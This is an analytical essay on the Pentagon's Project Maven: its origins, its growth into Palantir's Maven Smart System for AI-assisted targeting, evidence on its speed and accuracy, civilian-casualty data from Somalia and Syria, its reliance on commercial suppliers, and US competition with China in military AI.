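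Shanahan became director, under the under secretary for intelligence, and Cukor ran the project from day to day. A steering group with members from the services, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's lawyers provided oversight. But the team reported directly to Work every month, and he wanted the first report by 1 May, five days after he signed. Shanahan told OTH that Work called Maven "a department thing" and did not regard it as an intelligence project. Work gave it to the intelligence staff because nobody else was working fast enough or on a large enough scale. Work planned to decide later who should own it permanently, but he left on 14 July, before even one 90-day sprint could have finished.

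The memo came with no money. The team had no budget line, so it needed Congress to approve a $70 million transfer, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). That was about half of one per cent of the $12 billion to $15 billion that Work had once mentioned for testing his ideas. The request was too small to threaten anyone's brigades or ships, so starting this way was consistent with Perry's example.

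### Why drone video?

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought cameras much faster than it found people to watch the footage. Defense News reported that in early 2017 Shanahan said the shortage was in analysis more than in aircraft for the first time he could remember. He said that Kendall, the acquisition chief, had watched video from a small drone on a visit to Baghdad, asked who was analysing it, and was told that nobody was.

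Allen wrote that one drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team working around the clock could use only a fraction of it. Analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the numbers into a spreadsheet. Shanahan estimated that about 60 per cent of the footage showed nothing of interest because the drone was flying to or from somewhere. He gave the example of an analyst who spends 12 hours watching for a white pickup truck to enter or leave a compound. Software could watch for the truck while the analyst thought about what its movements meant. Reviewing video was also one of the slow steps that Work's theory of faster battle networks was meant to shorten.

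Computer vision was ready enough to try. Commercial software could already draw boxes around objects in ordinary scenes and name them. Manson found that the Maven team used a demonstration in which such software labelled the vehicles and baskets in a James Bond motorcycle chase through a market. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports that Cukor said in July 2017 that computer vision was ready for use, while many other tasks were not. He planned to begin with 38 classes of object.

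Mistakes in analyzing drone video would also do less harm than mistakes in many other military tasks. Experts in companies and universities had advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. The advice made sense because image software makes errors that no person would. Arati Prabhakar, who ran DARPA under Obama, liked to show a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush that a program had described as a boy with a baseball bat. An analyst watching the same video can catch an error like that. Shanahan expected analysts to keep watching the video for the first few months, even when the software was working well.

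The team had less usable data than the experts had assumed. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old footage stored in cupboards, but could not use it with current systems. Shanahan remembered people driving around in pickup trucks to collect tapes. Someone then had to label the objects in each image so that the software could learn from them, and the first training sets needed more than 150,000 labelled images. The team tried using volunteers from the military services, some of whom got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images.

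### A counterterrorism task for a strategy against China

Project Maven started with the campaign against ISIS for mostly practical reasons, though ISIS had no battle network comparable to America's and defeating it did not require an offset strategy. About 95 per cent of the video that American drones and aircraft were shooting came from that campaign, in Iraq and Syria. The analysts were already at work, so they could try the software on real missions and tell the developers what was wrong with it. They could not test it this way for a hypothetical war with China. Manson adds that people saw a chance to save lives in the wars then under way.

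Work told Manson that he had always seen AI as a stepping stone to autonomy. Shanahan spoke of solving a manageable problem first, to "show early wins" before going on to harder ones.

But drone video from Iraq was an odd preparation for the war Work had in mind. Drones could circle there for hours because ISIS could do little to stop them, whereas China's air defences are built to do so. Software trained to find pickup trucks in a desert would also be of little use for finding warships. Maven could mainly pass on practical experience of labelling data, buying software quickly and getting analysts to use it. Even that took time to reach the Pacific. Manson reports that the team had "enormous difficulty" persuading Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, to use AI.

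Work had promised a faster battle network than any rival's, but Shanahan, the director of his best-known project, presented Maven as a way to avoid falling behind. When OTH asked him in November 2017 whether Maven would give the United States a distinct advantage, he answered that this was not a case of offsetting anybody and added, "We will, however, be offset if we do not do it." He was thinking of China's spending on AI.

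### Easing analysts' work, or finding targets?

In the memo, Work justified the first task as a way to reduce the burden on analysts, produce more intelligence and improve military decisions. Cukor told an audience in July 2017 that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Manson gives a different account of the aim in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book. She found that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. She told The Wire China that even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting" for several years. AI targeting was controversial and almost untested, and it belonged to military operations, whereas Maven belonged to an intelligence office. The founders did not want the project to fail before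 it started.

Manson's evidence for the intention comes from interviews with the founders. Some took place years later, when Maven had become famous for targeting and the founders had reason to claim that they had planned it. But statements from 2017 support them. In May of that year Shanahan listed targeting among the possible uses of the technology. In November he told OTH that the team was adding map coordinates to the objects the software detected, which would "allow for targeting", and he again named targeting as a later project. These remarks also suggest that the silence Manson describes was far from complete, since readers of the defence press could have learned that the Pentagon meant to do more than help tired analysts.

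Cukor's public statement is consistent with this, because software that finds a vehicle and gives its position to an officer, who decides whether to attack, is not selecting a target in the sense he meant. But his description of Maven left out what the intelligence might be used for.

*The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*, an outside analysis published as early as June 2017, pointed out that the team's ambitions went far beyond easing analysts' work, and that even labelling video could raise questions under the laws of war (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017). Whether forces may lawfully attack a person depends largely on that person's status, for example as a civilian or a member of an armed group. A label that helps to settle that status is part of the decision to attack, even if the office that produced it describes its work differently.

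## Has Maven delivered what the strategy promised?

After Work left in July 2017, the Pentagon's new leaders dropped the Third Offset label, and the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel met for the last time in mid-2018. The main ideas survived in the National Defense Strategy that Mattis published in January 2018. In it he put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism and promised broad investment in AI and autonomy, including quick use of commercial breakthroughs.

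That June the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the armed services, and Shanahan became its first director. One participant in the Third Offset later traced the centre to a briefing on Maven. So Maven succeeded as a pathfinder, but Work had promised more. He expected AI to make battle networks faster without making their decisions worse, commercial companies to supply much of it, and the result to give the United States an edge over China and Russia.

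### Speed

Work wanted Maven's software in use by the end of 2017, and the team met the deadline. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that in December the software reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where American special forces operated. It did not speed anything up at first. Kraus reports in his review of Manson's book that the operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it.

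The larger gains came with the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Cukor began developing with Palantir and others in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the platform puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map. By 2024 the version for the Middle East drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. An officer selects it, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The platform now covers sensing, deciding and acting, three of the four parts of Work's battle network.

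The public figures on speed measure different things. The last figure in the table comes from Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2022 | About 70 on some days, 267 at most | Possible targets passed to Ukrainian forces | Manson's book, in Kraus |
| Before Maven, then with it | Under 100 a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Targets the United States could hit | An intelligence official, to Manson |
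| Iran, first 24 hours, 2026 | More than 1,000 | Targets struck | CSIS |
| Iran, 38 days, 2026 | 13,000 | Targets struck | Stanley, in Harper |

The Ukrainian figures are counts of leads. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that had tested the platform since 2020, called these leads "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. Each typically gave a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. Ukrainian troops still had to decide whether to fire and, if they did, hit the target.

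The daily capacities come from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which builds Maven's image-recognition models and so has a reason to present them well. The official credited computer vision with the rise to 1,000, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with the rise to 5,000. American forces in Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, or 7 per cent of the supposed capacity of 5,000, based on Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets over 38 days.

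Finding targets probably no longer limited the campaign, though a shortage of aircraft, munitions or things worth hitting may have. In the talk that Harper reported, Stanley asked whether the Pentagon had supply chains for months or years of such fighting. Two weeks earlier, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), he had said that the war showed the need for a better view of munitions stocks and that the platform was taking on logistics, readiness and budget data. Those data would extend the platform to sustainment, the remaining part of Work's battle network. But tracking munitions does not produce more of them, which was close to Hasik's objection in 2018.

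CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. But planners usually choose many opening-day targets well in advance, so the total is a poor measure of how fast a network can find something new and strike it. A series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 provides better evidence. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise has no real enemy trying to break the network, but the reduction in staff is still very large, and it gives some support to Work's argument that a force built around people was becoming unaffordable.

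Striking more targets does not necessarily win a war. A former member of the military's special operations command told Manson that American forces had been very good at killing people, "but it didn't get us very far". In June 2026, after 40 days of war in Iran, Airwars' *U.S. Forces* described a peace deal as still uncertain.

### Accuracy

Work had said that machines should decide at least as well as people, but Maven's first software did not. More than half of its early detections were wrong. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, accuracy fell below 30 per cent and at times below 10, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site The Intercept.

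Software whose alerts are usually false can still help if people have time to check each one. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The rate of false alarms does not measure how often the software missed something, or how often people did.

The people reviewing Maven's targets may not have much time for each decision. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

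Supporters believe better software would prevent mistaken killings. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the victims would have lived if the military had got AI for its drone cameras sooner, and blamed resistance at Google for the delay. A Google engineer who had opposed the work complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Software might help by noticing a civilian whom a tired analyst misses, but the operators in Kabul were already watching the car they hit. They misread what its driver, an aid worker, was doing, and software that labels vehicles would not have corrected them.

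A 2019 raid in Syria raises the same problem. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars investigation, describes how special forces attacked the compound of ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He said all three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim, then opened a second review but never released the results. If Barakat is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the detection led to an attack on three civilians.

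#### The Somalia figures

The same investigation, published in November 2026, looked for a wider pattern in Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia. It compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
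| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians; the other 19 deaths reflect a deadlier average strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period, so chance alone could explain the difference.

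The comparison shows that the timing coincides but does not establish a cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let lower-level commanders approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. December 2017 is also a doubtful dividing line, because the operators disconnected the software after it arrived.

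Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. That is fair, but if looser rules were increasing harm at the same time, these data could not have shown a reduction from AI. The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' minimum count for all the years since 2007 as 71, when the military's own count was two. Airwars now records 104 for just four of those years.

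The military itself may not know whether Maven has delivered what the strategy promised. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said computer vision had helped to find them. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the technology officer had described. Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can test whether Maven's decisions are as good as people's. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since cut key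 civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database.

### Commercial supply

Google was one of Maven's first suppliers. In 2018 its employees protested after discovering the contract, and the company decided not to renew it. Google also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. Its withdrawal did limited practical damage to Maven. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported the work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the maintenance. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place.

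Palantir gained the most from Maven. Its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down when it joined the project. In May 2024 it won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The platform had about 20,000 users in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units covered by its licence.

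In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, who holds Work's old post of deputy secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. For 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the system, over twenty times the $70 million that Maven needed to start. So Work was right that commercial firms could supply military AI quickly and on a large scale.

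The Pentagon now depends heavily on a few companies. Maven's language-model functions ran on Claude, a model from Anthropic, which was the first leading AI company to offer its models on classified networks. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another.

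Replacing Palantir would probably be harder, since its software connects all the parts of the platform. The company's role is also growing beyond Maven. In August 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to find up to $243.9 million for Palantir services connected with munitions production, but did not name the products (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*).

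### An advantage over China and Russia

Gentile and colleagues judged in 2021 that it was too early to say whether the Third Offset had worked. The best evidence since then comes from Ukraine, where Maven helped to fight Russia, one of the two rivals Work had in mind. It was useful but not decisive. Snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered the software, and Airwars describes the results as mixed. The war in Iran is weaker evidence, because Iran had no battle network comparable to America's.

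China could attack the network. Maven relies less on drones since its developers began training models on satellite photographs in 2020. Satellites are harder to destroy or jam, but China has weapons against them too. The Smart System also runs in the cloud, so it needs working communications. The 2027 budget request includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre that troops with poor connections could use, which suggests this problem remains.

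The Smart System is meant to be the core of a larger plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

China has a similar programme. Its government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military described a newer concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which big data and AI would quickly find weak points in the American operational system for Chinese forces to strike. This closely resembles Work's idea of making an enemy's whole system fail.

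Outside assessments of who is ahead are indirect. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024 and found that Chinese defence experts saw several technological obstacles to using military AI. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that China aimed to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That implies the United States led in AI generally at the time, but this lead might not carry over to a war. But a British defence official told Manson that American counterparts had whispered "We're not ready" about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

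The United States probably leads in practical experience. It has used Maven in several wars, whereas China has not fought a major one since 1979. That experience may be harder to copy than software, but Hasik's point about distance and numbers still applies.
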